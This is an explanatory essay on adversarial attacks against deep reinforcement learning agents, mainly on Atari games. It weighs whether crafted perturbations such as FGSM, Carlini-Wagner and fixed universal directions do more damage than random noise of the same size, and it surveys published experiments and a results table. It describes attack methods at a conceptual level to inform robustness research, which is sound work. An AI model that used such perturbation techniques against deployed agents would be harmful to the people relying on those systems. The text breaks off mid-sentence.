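# Do deep reinforcement learning agents fail because perturbations are adversarial, or because of any noise at all?

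## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. The trained system is called an agent, and the function that maps its input to an action is called its policy. Since 2013, researchers have trained such agents to play Atari 2600 video games from the pixels on the screen, sometimes better than human experts. The same agents can start to lose badly when someone alters those pixels by an amount too small for a person to see.

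Most early work on this weakness used crafted perturbations, also called adversarial perturbations, which an algorithm computes to make the policy choose badly. Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2019) wrote in *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* that, to their knowledge, nobody had settled whether "the adversarial nature of the noise or simply the presence of noise" makes the agents fail. Their own agents also scored lower under random noise, and they suspected this was because Atari games have a narrow range of images.

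### From the screen to an action

An Atari frame is a colour image 210 pixels high and 160 wide. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) converted each frame to greyscale, shrank it to 110 by 84 pixels and cropped it to an 84-by-84 square around the playing area, only because their graphics-card code required square images. Inkawhich and colleagues resized frames directly to 84 by 84 and scaled the grey values to run from 0 to 1. Both teams gave the network a stack of the last four frames, since a single frame of Pong shows the ball's position but not its direction. This stack, called the observation, contains 4 × 84 × 84 = 28,224 numbers.

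Describing the game itself takes far less data. The console's working memory holds 1,024 bits, and those bits contain the true state of the game (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018, *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning*). So the screens that a game can produce are a tiny fraction of the arrays of 28,224 numbers that the network could receive. The training distribution, meaning the range and frequency of observations that the agent met while learning, covers even fewer screens.

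The network usually passes the observation through three convolutional layers, which detect local visual patterns, and then through a fully connected layer. It outputs one number for each available action, and the meaning of these numbers depends on the training method. In a deep Q-network (DQN), the method from 2013, each number is a Q-value, an estimate of the total future reward from taking that action and playing well afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value.

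Policy-gradient methods instead produce a probability for each action, and training raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Badia and colleagues, 2016) introduced A3C, which runs many copies of the agent in parallel and trains a second output to estimate how promising the current position is. A2C is the same method with the copies updating in step. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) proposed PPO, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set ratio, such as 20 percent, in one round of updates.

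### Measuring a change

A perturbation adds some amount $\delta_i$ to each of the $d = 28{,}224$ numbers in the observation. Researchers cap its size with a limit, usually written $\epsilon$ (epsilon), on one of two measures:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. The two norms can order the same two changes differently. Turning one black pixel white in one frame gives an L-infinity size of 1, the largest possible, and an L2 size of 1. Brightening all 28,224 pixel values by 0.01 gives an L-infinity size of 0.01 but an L2 size of 0.01 × √28,224 = 1.68.

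An epsilon therefore means little without its norm. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, made L2 and L-infinity limits comparable by setting the L2 limit to $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$, the length of a change that moves each of the $d$ numbers by $\epsilon$. Inkawhich and colleagues illustrated their attacks on Pong without this conversion, using an L-infinity example at 0.03 and an L2 example at 2.4. A change of 0.03 to every number has length 5.04, so the change in the L2 example is less than half as long.

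An ordinary 8-bit image stores 256 levels of brightness, about 0.004 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, so a change of 0.001 to a stored pixel value is lost to rounding when the image is saved as 8-bit again. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that there is no good reason for a classifier to respond to changes finer than its sensor can record.

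Neither norm measures how noticeable a change is to a person. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel barely alters how it looks, but it can greatly change the pixel values along every edge. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2020) reports that many robustness studies still use norm limits. It treats rotations and changes of colour or brightness as a separate class.

### Crafted perturbations and random noise

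The standard crafted perturbation comes from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues devised for image classifiers:

$$x^{*} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $\theta$ is the network's weights, $y$ is the answer treated as correct, and $J$ is the loss, which grows as the network's output departs from $y$. Training computes how $J$ changes with the weights and adjusts them to reduce $J$, whereas FGSM keeps the weights fixed, computes how $J$ changes with each pixel (the gradient), and changes the pixels to increase $J$. The sign function keeps only whether each pixel should go up or down, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by the full $\epsilon$. Under an L2 limit, the attacker keeps the gradient's proportions and rescales it to length $\epsilon$.

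For a photograph, $y$ is the label that a person gave it. Nobody has labeled the right move in a frame of Pong, so Huang and colleagues used the agent's preferred action as $y$, assuming that a well-trained agent usually prefers a good one. The loss is then the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy assigns to that action, so raising the loss lowers the probability.

DQN always picks the action with the highest Q-value. A tiny change to a pixel almost never changes that choice, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere and can't be used to compute the attack. Huang and colleagues therefore converted the Q-values into probabilities with the softmax function, but only to compute the attack. The agent still played the action with the highest Q-value.

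This choice of label also limits the attack. FGSM pushes the agent away from its current action but does not control which action replaces it, and the replacement may be harmless. Pong offers six actions, but Kos and Song (2017) checked them by hand in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* and found only three distinct effects: move up, move down and do nothing. Changing an action therefore does not always lose a point, so studies of agents measure the game score.

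Uniform random noise needs no gradient and no knowledge of the policy:

$$x' = x + u, \qquad u_i \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(-\epsilon, \epsilon)$$

Random noise changes each pixel by its own independent random amount. Under the same L-infinity limit, this noise has a typical L2 norm of about $97\epsilon$, compared with $168\epsilon$ for an FGSM perturbation, because most pixels change by less than the maximum. A cleaner control adds either $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ to each pixel with equal probability. That noise matches a full FGSM perturbation in both norms and differs only in which pixels go up and which go down. Kos and Song instead drew each value between 0 and a maximum $\beta$. Their noise never darkens a pixel and raises the average brightness by $\beta/2$, so it combines random variation with a uniform brightening.

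Goodfellow and colleagues gave a reason to expect that it matters which pixels are raised and which are lowered. Suppose the network's output were a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, with weights of average size $m$. FGSM changes every pixel in the direction that pushes the output the same way, so the output shifts by $\epsilon m n$. Under random noise the contributions mostly cancel, and the expected shift is zero. If all the weights have the same size, the typical shift under uniform noise is $\epsilon m\sqrt{n/3}$. For 28,224 inputs, the FGSM shift is then about 290 times the typical random one.

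Real networks are not weighted sums, so the figure of 290 illustrates how cancellation works but is not a forecast for any agent. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation on image classifiers and found that the network's output bends more along the FGSM direction than along a random one, which contradicts the assumption behind that explanation.

### Three claims inside one question

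The question from 2019 offers a choice between two causes, but it runs together three claims that can be true or false separately.

One claim is that random noise alone can make an agent fail. It is true if the agent's score collapses at some level of noise that is small by human standards. A single experiment can establish this claim, which implies nothing about crafted perturbations.

Another claim is that crafted perturbations cause agents' failures only because they are noise. If so, random noise should do about as much damage as a crafted perturbation of the same size. Testing this requires comparing the two on the same agent at the same epsilon, because showing that random noise does damage is not enough.

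The remaining claim is that both kinds of change work because they produce an off-distribution input, an observation unlike any in the training distribution, which the network was never trained to handle. Inkawhich and colleagues leaned toward this view when they pointed out that Atari frames lack the noise, occlusion and lighting changes found in natural images. In 2018, Such and colleagues made a similar assumption when they added noise to observations to test "slightly out-of-distribution" play.

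Random noise can be enough to make an agent fail, but a crafted perturbation can do so at a much smaller size. In the weighted-sum model, if a crafted perturbation of 0.001 is just large enough to change the preferred action, uniform noise of about 0.29 will typically produce a shift of the same size. Kos and Song found a similar but smaller gap in an A3C agent playing Pong. Random noise with a maximum of 0.02 did little harm and noise of 0.05 or more severely degraded play, while FGSM succeeded at much lower levels (they tested 0.001 and 0.005).

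The off-distribution claim is harder to define precisely. An FGSM perturbation and coin-flip noise of the same epsilon both cover the screen in speckle that no Atari game produces, and they look about equally unlike the training data. If one makes the agent fail and the other does not, being off-distribution cannot be the whole reason. One could reply that some directions away from the training data are far worse than others, but then the direction explains much of the failure.

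Agents can also fail without any strange input. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) describes a gridworld, a simple environment in which an agent moves between squares, where an adversary reports a neighbouring square instead of the true one. This can keep the agent from its goal, even though the false report is itself an ordinary observation. The case is quite different from Atari because the adversary withholds information the agent needs, whereas faint speckle on a Pong screen leaves the ball visible.

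### What depends on the answer

The answer determines what a developer should defend against. Inkawhich and colleagues imagined a vehicle that sends its camera feed over a wireless network to a server, where an agent decides how to steer. In their scenario, an adversary can alter the images on the way. If small perturbations are dangerous only when crafted, the developer has to worry about that adversary and what they can learn about the policy. If small random noise is enough, a cheap sensor or a poor signal could cause the same failure without an attack.

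The two worries call for different goals in training. Write $R(\pi, \delta)$ for the score that a policy $\pi$ earns under perturbation $\delta$. Protection against sensor noise means a high average score, and protection against an attacker means a high score in the worst case:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim \text{noise}}\,[R(\pi,\delta)] \qquad\qquad \max_\pi\; \min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} R(\pi,\delta)$$

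*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks and defences, gives the worst-case form as the usual objective of robust reinforcement learning. A policy that keeps its score under every perturbation up to $\epsilon$ also keeps it under random noise within that limit. A policy that withstands random noise may still fail in the worst case, because the perturbations that ruin it may be so rare that random sampling never finds them. However, worst-case protection takes more computation. Adversarial training requires substantial computing power, according to the survey, so a developer who faces only sensor faults might reasonably choose not to use it.

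The answer also affects what an attack study proves. A drop in an agent's score under a crafted perturbation can be attributed to the crafting only if random noise of the same size would not have lowered the score. Huang and colleagues compared three norms, four games and three training algorithms, but did not include random noise in the comparison. This omission is more serious for larger perturbations. It probably matters little for their smallest ones, since scores often halved at an epsilon of 0.001, a twentieth of the noise that Kos and Song's Pong agent tolerated.

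*Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021) excludes random noise from its attacks on the ground that a defender would easily detect it. That is a fair reason for an attacker to avoid noise, but it doesn't show how much of the attacks' damage random noise would also have done. Other studies do compare the two, including one by Wu and colleagues, who describe an attack on robot-manipulation and driving agents with results that random perturbations could not match.

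Inkawhich and colleagues especially needed such a control because they wanted to show that perturbations computed on a separate network, trained on a task related to the agent's, would also harm the agent. If any noise could make the agent fail, its failure would not be evidence that the attack had transferred. So they attacked only noise-hardened agents, which had trained with uniform random noise added to their observations.

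## The case that any noise is enough

The strong form of this position is that it hardly matters whether a perturbation is crafted to mislead the agent. On this view, an agent trained only on clean Atari frames fails when the frames are altered, and computing a perturbation from its policy is just one of many ways to alter them. Inkawhich and colleagues provided an experiment and an explanation that support this view, although they did not claim that crafting is irrelevant.

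### The noise test

The team trained DQN and PPO agents on the video games Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest. BASE agents learned from ordinary frames, while AUG agents learned from frames with uniform random noise added. The team then added uniform noise to the observations of both kinds of agent and averaged their scores over 10 complete games.

Inkawhich and colleagues concluded that "small uniform random noise significantly impacts agent performance". Training on noise made the agents more robust and did not significantly lower their scores on clean frames. The researchers kept the test and its wording when they presented the work at a conference in 2020. Both versions show the results in a graph, but the text doesn't quantify "small" or "significantly".

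Ten episodes is a small sample for some of these games. In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an undisturbed A2C agent averaged 634 points on Space Invaders, with a spread of 148. If that spread is the standard deviation between games, two averages over 10 games can differ by 130 points by chance. The small sample matters less for Pong, where the undisturbed agent in the same study always won by the maximum of 21 points. Inkawhich and colleagues also don't mention repeating their training runs, and two agents trained the same way may differ in how fragile they are.

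### How clean frames could make an agent fragile

"We believe that this fragility is due to the narrow training data distribution," Inkawhich and colleagues wrote. They contrast Atari frames with photographs. Photographs usually contain some camera grain, objects in them often hide parts of one another, and the light changes from one picture to the next, so a network trained on them has to cope with all this. Atari frames have no camera grain or changes of light, so a network trained on them never has to handle even faint noise and can come to depend on exact pixel values without losing any reward. Inkawhich's group describes this as a higher risk of overfitting, which means learning quirks of the training data that do not hold elsewhere.

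A simplified network whose output is a weighted sum of pixels shows how this could work. Suppose one pixel has the same value $c$ in every training frame. Its contribution, $wc$, is then the same in every frame and could be replaced by a constant, so training on clean frames does not force the weight $w$ to be small. If noise $u$ is added to the pixel, the contribution becomes $w(c+u)$. The output therefore changes by $wu$, which can be large even when the noise is small if $w$ is large.

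Training on noise removes this freedom. If the simplified network learns by reducing its squared error against a target $y$, its average error under uniform noise of size $\epsilon$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w\cdot(x+u)-y)^2\big] = (w\cdot x-y)^2 + \frac{\epsilon^2}{3}\,\|w\|_2^2$$

The last term grows with the weights, so training now shrinks any weight that doesn't help reduce the rest of the loss, including those on pixels that never change. A real Atari network is more constrained than this one because its convolutional layers apply the same weights across the whole screen, so the weights applied to empty background are also applied to the ball. Its fully connected layer has separate weights for each part of the screen, though, so the same problem can arise there.

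If narrow training is the problem, agents should also do worse under unfamiliar changes that involve neither an attacker nor noise, and experiments fit that prediction. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) tested DQN and PPO agents, along with C51, a relative of DQN that predicts a range of possible future rewards instead of one average. The agents trained for 40 million frames on the standard games only and played those reasonably well. They lost score to varying degrees when the researchers shifted colours or altered the objects or their behaviour. The paper attributes this to overfitting to visual features.

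*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion using HackAtari, a collection of more than 200 variations on Atari games. People can usually adapt easily to its colour changes and simplified rules, but agents' policies often prove brittle. These results make the overfitting argument more plausible, but they support its claim about noise only indirectly. Recolouring a game can hide an object from an agent that recognised it by its brightness, and changing a rule can make a formerly good move bad, but faint noise has neither effect.

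### Attacks that did no better than noise

The strongest experimental support came a few months later from *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information* (Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2019), which studied an attacker who can watch an agent play but knows nothing about its network or training. The attacker records 500 episodes and trains a separate model to predict the agent's next actions from its recent observations and actions. These models averaged about 90 percent accuracy. The attacker then computes perturbations against the model and feeds them to the agent.

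Zhao and colleagues compared Gaussian noise, which draws each change from a bell curve, with FGSM and projected gradient descent (PGD) perturbations of equal L2 size. PGD takes several smaller gradient steps instead of FGSM's one. Their targets included DQN agents on Pong and Space Invaders, and DQN, A2C and Rainbow (DQN with several later improvements) agents on Cartpole, a task in which the agent balances a pole on a cart using four input numbers. Over 20 runs per setting, the crafted perturbations lowered scores no more efficiently than the noise did. "Nothing significantly outperforms random jamming," they wrote, though in their abstract they report a marginal lead for crafted perturbations in many cases.

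This is good evidence that a weak attack can look strong when nobody compares it with noise, but much weaker evidence that crafting perturbations never matters. The perturbations exploited weaknesses of the prediction model, and a model can predict an agent's actions well while responding quite differently from the agent to small changes in the pixels. Zhao and colleagues also noticed that their attacks lost effectiveness after they began. They suspected that the disturbed agent was reaching situations the model had never seen. An attacker with access to the agent's own network has neither problem.

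They did credit crafted perturbations with one advantage over noise. Their "time-bomb" attack altered a single observation to change an action one to nine steps later, with success rates as high as 89 percent. However, their table of success rates doesn't include random noise, and the perturbations could change a pixel by as much as 0.3, six times the level at which noise severely degraded Kos and Song's Pong agent. Noise of that size might also have changed many later actions, so this claim needs the same random-noise baseline that they demanded of other researchers.

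### Where the inference outruns the test

The noise test shows that agents can fail without crafted perturbations, but it can't rule out that crafting makes perturbations more damaging, because Inkawhich and colleagues did not attack the BASE agents with crafted perturbations for comparison. A BASE agent might lose half its score under noise and all of it under a crafted perturbation a tenth as large, and the noise test would measure only the first loss.

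Kos and Song had already compared random noise with crafted perturbations on Pong in 2017 and found the crafted ones far more effective. Inkawhich and colleagues do not cite that work in either version of their paper. Their remark that the matter was unclear "to our knowledge" was less accurate than it seemed, at least for Pong, but a test of one agent on one game could hardly have settled the question for DQN and PPO on four games.

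The explanation is also less well supported than the result. The authors offer it as a belief, and they measured neither how varied Atari frames are nor whether agents trained on more varied images resist noise better. The explanation predicts the AUG agents' success, but other explanations could too, because training with noise would probably help an agent whatever had made it fragile. For example, an agent could be fragile because its two best actions have nearly equal values. A better experiment would be to train agents on more varied images without added noise, and then test them on noise.

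Inkawhich, who led the Atari study, later included it as a chapter in a doctoral dissertation, *From Adversaries to Anomalies* (2024). The dissertation defines anomalous inputs as those that differ from the training data and so cause undesirable behaviour, and it treats crafted perturbations as a serious but "fairly niche" kind. This is a sensible way to rank practical risks, since most unusual inputs do not come from an attacker. It does not explain why some departures from the training data do so much more damage than others of the same size.

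### Why attack studies need a noise control

The noise test does firmly support one conclusion about method: a study that attacks agents trained only on clean frames needs a noise control. Let $R_{\text{clean}}$, $R_{\text{noise}}$ and $R_{\text{crafted}}$ be an agent's average scores on clean observations, under random noise, and under a crafted perturbation of the same size. The total loss splits into two parts:

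$$R_{\text{clean}} - R_{\text{crafted}} = \underbrace{(R_{\text{clean}} - R_{\text{noise}})}_{\text{lost to noise alone}} + \underbrace{(R_{\text{noise}} - R_{\text{crafted}})}_{\text{added by crafting}}$$

Without a noise control, a researcher can measure the total loss in score but not how much of it noise alone would cause. That share varied widely for the A2C agents in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. On Space Invaders, random noise with a limit of 0.014 cut the average score from 634 to 459. Crafted perturbations under the same limit cut it to between 27 and 183, depending on the attack, so noise alone accounts for roughly 29 to 39 percent of the loss. On Pong, at a limit of 0.008, noise did not lower the agent's score, while nearly every attack made it lose by the maximum margin, so crafting accounts for the whole loss.

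To separate the effect of noise from that of adversarial crafting, Inkawhich and colleagues attacked only noise-hardened agents for the rest of their paper. If noise no longer lowers an agent's score, almost all the damage from an attack must come from how the perturbation was crafted. Their attacks still lowered these agents' scores, which counts against the strong form of the view that any noise is enough.

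This solution works only for changes that resemble the training noise, and an L2 limit allows some that do not. A perturbation of length 2.4, the size in their L2 illustration, changes each of the 28,224 input values by about 0.014 if it is spread evenly, but if it is concentrated on 100 of them, it changes each of those by 0.24. An agent trained on faint noise across the whole input may have no practice with large changes to a few pixels, so random changes of that kind would be a fairer control.

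Noise-hardening can also damage an agent. *Exploring the Training Robustness of Distributional Reinforcement Learning against Noisy State Observations* (2021) added Gaussian noise throughout training on Breakout. At a standard deviation of 0.05, DQN's performance fell dramatically and its training diverged, meaning its estimates grew uncontrollably. C51 and a similar method, QR-DQN, lost only a little performance. The finding by Inkawhich and colleagues that hardening only slightly reduced performance on clean frames therefore does not hold for every algorithm and noise level.

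Testing random noise alongside the attack avoids both difficulties, and many later studies do this. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* uses random noise as a baseline for DQN, PPO and A2C agents on three Atari games, with perturbation limits up to 0.01. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* reports results for a random-noise attack and for the most effective attack by Inkawhich and colleagues, which computes perturbations on a network trained to imitate the agent, over 50 episodes.

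Studies of multi-agent reinforcement learning have since adopted the control. *SAJA* (2025) uses the coin-flip kind of noise, which matches an FGSM perturbation in both norms. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tries several kinds of noise, including one that only raises values and one that drifts slowly, so that an error at one step tends to persist into the next. At each size it reports whichever kind did the most harm, which makes the comparison harder for the crafted attacks. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses uniform noise to measure whether unstructured changes are "sufficient to induce safety violations", which is close to the question from 2019.

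One of these controls, run outside Atari, contradicts the strong position. *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) applied the attack method of Inkawhich and colleagues to a PPO agent that manages electricity use. Random noise had to be almost ten times as large to reach a similar success rate, and it caused no significant loss at any size tested, up to 0.2. Crafted perturbations of about 0.13 raised power consumption to the level expected with no controller. The agent's inputs are not game frames, so the result is compatible with the idea that Atari's clean images make agents unusually sensitive to noise. But it also shows that an agent can tolerate random noise and still fail under a smaller crafted perturbation.

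## The case that the crafted direction does the damage

The opposing view is that a trained policy has weak directions, and an agent fails when a perturbation pushes its observation along one of them. An observation has 28,224 dimensions, so random noise almost never lines up with a weak direction, but an attacker can compute one from the policy's gradient. If this view is right, crafted perturbations should ruin an agent's performance at sizes where random noise does almost nothing.

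### Failures at very small sizes

The early evidence came from Huang and colleagues, who in 2017 attacked agents playing Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. The agents had been trained with DQN, A3C or TRPO (trust region policy optimization, a forerunner of PPO that also limits how far each update can move the policy). For each game and algorithm, the team trained five policies from different starting weights and attacked up to three of the best. Even the smallest perturbations, with an epsilon of 0.001, often halved the score, but the team had no random-noise control.

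Another of their experiments partly makes up for the missing control. They computed some perturbations on the target agent's own network, some on another policy trained with the same algorithm, and some on a policy trained with a different algorithm. At the same epsilon, the perturbations did less damage the less the attacker knew about the target. If only size mattered, all three kinds would have done about the same damage.

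One exception was an attack in which Huang and colleagues limited the total change across all pixels (the L1 norm) instead of the largest change to any one pixel. This attack made big changes to a few pixels, and in one Pong frame it drew a fake ball below the real one. Its perturbations worked nearly as well on agents trained with a different algorithm. But a fake ball could mislead almost any Pong player, so the attack's success is weaker evidence of a hidden flaw in a particular network.

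### One direction added to every frame

Korkmaz (2022) ran the best-controlled test of this view in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*. An MDP (Markov decision process) is the formal description of an environment in which an agent acts, so each Atari game is one MDP.

Since a changed action does not always cost points, Korkmaz defines sensitivity by the agent's reward and not by its actions. A vector $v$ is a high-sensitivity direction for a policy if, for some $\epsilon > 0$,

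$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid s_t + \epsilon v] \ll \mathbb{E}[R \mid s_t] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}[R \mid s_t + \epsilon r] \approx \mathbb{E}[R \mid s_t]$$

Here $R$ is the total reward, with later rewards counting for less, $s_t$ is the true observation at step $t$, and $r$ is a random direction of the same length as $v$. The definition therefore includes a random control, since $v$ qualifies only if it does more harm than $r$.

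Korkmaz found candidates by taking one observation from a random point in one episode and searching for the smallest change that would make the agent choose a worse action there. The Carlini-Wagner method keeps the sum of squared pixel changes small. The elastic-net method also keeps the sum of absolute changes small, which concentrates the change in fewer pixels.

Korkmaz then rescaled the perturbation to a fixed L2 length, $\kappa$, and added it to every observation in a different episode. In a harder test, the perturbation came from one game and the attacked agent played another, so both the images and the network were different. As a baseline, Korkmaz computed a new perturbation for each observation. All the perturbations had length $\kappa$, and Gaussian noise of that length had no significant effect.

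The agents were double DQNs, a variant of DQN that corrects its tendency to overestimate Q-values. Korkmaz averaged their scores over 10 episodes and reported the impact of each perturbation:

$$\text{Impact} = \frac{S_{\text{clean}} - S_{\text{perturbed}}}{S_{\text{clean}} - S_{\text{worst}}}$$

$S_{\text{worst}}$ is the score from taking the worst possible action at every step. An impact of 0 means no harm and 1 means total failure. In the table, "fresh" means a new perturbation for each observation, "reused" means one direction from another episode of the same game, and "other game" means one direction from a different game.

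| Game | Gaussian noise | Elastic-net, fresh | Elastic-net, reused | Elastic-net, other game | Carlini-Wagner, fresh | Carlini-Wagner, reused | Carlini-Wagner, other game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| RoadRunner | 0.03 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| JamesBond | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| CrazyClimber | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
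| TimePilot | 0.03 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Pong | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

A reused elastic-net direction had an impact of 0.52 to 1.00 within a game and 0.31 to 0.99 across games. Gaussian noise of the same length had an impact of 0.03 to 0.08, so the damage depends on the perturbation's direction, not just its length.

The Carlini-Wagner results are less consistent. A direction reused within a game did severe damage in Pong, CrazyClimber and RoadRunner, but in BankHeist (impact 0.12) and JamesBond (0.02) it did no more harm than noise, allowing for sampling error. Computing a fresh Carlini-Wagner perturbation for each observation in BankHeist raised the impact to 0.69. The BankHeist agent was therefore easy to attack, but a direction computed from one observation did not work on the others.

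In JamesBond, even fresh perturbations did little more damage than noise, while a reused elastic-net direction did a great deal. Korkmaz traced the difference to the agent's actions. Fresh perturbations made the agent choose a different action each time, whereas the reused direction kept pushing it toward the same action, so it couldn't jump far enough to clear obstacles. In CrazyClimber, a similar push left the agent stuck in one place when almost any other action would probably have freed it. The damage a perturbation does therefore depends partly on whether the agent's mistakes accumulate.

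The definition compares $v$ with a single random direction held for a whole episode, but Korkmaz does not specify whether the Gaussian control in the experiments held its noise fixed or redrew it at every step. Redrawn noise would push the agent in a different direction each frame, so the agent's errors might not build up. Fixed random noise would therefore be the fairer comparison.

The control has the same weakness as the noise-hardened agents of Inkawhich and colleagues. Both rely on noise spread over every pixel, which is a poor match for the larger, sparser changes that an L2 limit allows and the elastic-net method favours. Some of the damage might come from a few conspicuous pixels, like the fake ball in Pong. That could help explain why elastic-net directions carried over between games so much better than Carlini-Wagner ones. In CrazyClimber, for example, their impacts were 0.99 and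 0.04 respectively. A random perturbation confined to equally few pixels would test this. The Carlini-Wagner method doesn't favour sparse changes, so its high impacts in Pong and RoadRunner are harder to explain this way.

Korkmaz repeated the test on agents trained to withstand crafted perturbations. A direction computed on an ordinary agent had an impact on these agents of 0.40 in RoadRunner, 0.76 in BankHeist and 1.00 in Pong, while Gaussian noise had an impact of 0.06 or less. Directions from a different game had impacts of 0.24 to 0.66. So training against crafted perturbations did not remove the directions to which both these agents and ordinary ones were vulnerable.

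### Support from other attacks

A separate group, Tekgul and colleagues, found in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* that one fixed perturbation can defeat agents trained with other algorithms. They recorded one episode, kept the observations in which the choice of action mattered most, and built a single perturbation intended to change the agent's action in 95 percent of them. They tested it on DQN, PPO and A2C agents in Pong, Breakout and Freeway. At an L-infinity limit of 0.004 or more, it cut the score by more than half in every case, while random noise caused no significant drop at any size up to 0.01.

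Unlike Korkmaz's attack, this one doesn't depend on luck with a single observation. It also limits how much each pixel can change, so a few conspicuous pixels can't explain the result. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* includes a stricter version that adds the same pattern to all four frames in the stack, which was effective at limits of about 0.006 and above.

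Newer agents may be harder to defeat with a fixed pattern. In *CIVA*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attacked DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and keeps a memory of what it has seen. A fixed perturbation limited to 24/255, or about 0.094, lowered its Pong score only from 21 to 18. They also report that much smaller limits barely harm DreamerV3. By comparison, a limit of 0.01 had been enough to make an ordinary DQN agent lose Pong by the maximum margin.

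Their own attack did better, and it included an unusually direct test of whether a perturbation's direction matters. They first computed 600 perturbations that lowered the agent's estimate of its future reward. From these they extracted the 32 directions, out of 12,288 dimensions, that accounted for most of the variation. During play, the attacker could use only combinations of those 32. The restricted attack lowered DreamerV3's Pong score to 3 and cut the reward by 26 percent in a task where a simulated robot has to walk.

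Wang and colleagues then replaced the 32 directions with 32 random ones and left the rest of the attack unchanged. The attacker could still choose the most harmful combination of these directions, but the loss of reward on the walking task fell to 7 percent. The averages come from only five episodes and the test used one agent design, but the gap between the two attacks is large. It suggests that even in a modern agent, harmful perturbations can be concentrated in a small part of the space of possible changes.

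Similar results exist outside reinforcement learning. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (2025) tested robot policies that learn by imitating demonstrations. In one task, a policy scored 0.99 under random noise and 0.00 under a fixed perturbation computed for it.

### Why random noise would miss

Korkmaz proved that such directions must exist in a simplified policy. In this policy, the observation $s$ has $n$ numbers, each action $a$ has a weight vector $w_a$, and the agent takes the action with the highest score $w_a \cdot s$. Korkmaz assumes that the weight vectors have similar lengths and do not point in nearly the same direction, and that some action $b$ is a serious mistake in many situations.

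Adding $\epsilon w_b$ to the observation raises the score of action $b$ by $\epsilon\|w_b\|^2$. It raises every other action's score by at most a fraction $\alpha$ of that amount, where $\alpha$ is less than 1. If no action ever leads $b$ by more than $d$, the agent will choose $b$ in all of these situations once

$$\epsilon > \frac{d}{(1-\alpha)\,\|w_b\|^2}$$

One fixed vector is therefore enough to cause the same mistake again and again, as happened in JamesBond.

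When $n$ is large, a random vector of the same length is almost perpendicular to every weight vector, so it typically changes an action's score by only about $1/\sqrt{n}$ as much as a vector pointing along that action's weights. For an Atari observation, $n$ is 28,224, so the ratio is about 1/168. (The earlier figure of 290 compared changes with the same L-infinity limit, not the same length.) If the best action has a clear lead, the chance that random noise of this length changes the agent's choice shrinks exponentially as $n$ grows.

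The same geometry could explain why the random directions in *CIVA* are weak. A typical set of 32 random directions in a space of 12,288 dimensions captures only about 5 percent of the length of a given gradient. An attacker restricted to those directions can therefore follow only a small part of the gradient, however well they combine them.

Korkmaz's proof covers only linear policies. Korkmaz considers it plausible that deep networks behave similarly if they have only a few sensitive directions. However, in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023), Korkmaz found an "abundance" of them, including some that an attacker can find without knowing the policy. This does not necessarily undermine the argument, because if these directions spanned 100 of 28,224 dimensions, only about 6 percent of a random perturbation's length would lie within them. But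 if they spanned thousands, random noise would disrupt the network much more.

### Are these directions features of the games?

An agent's weak directions could come from accidents in its own weights or from something in the games. Korkmaz favours the second explanation, drawing on a theory from image classification. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that images contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that help to predict the right label. Training a classifier only for accuracy does not discourage it from using these patterns, and an attacker can reverse them with a tiny change to the image.

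In the two-class case, with labels $y = \pm 1$, a feature is a function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number. It is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation:

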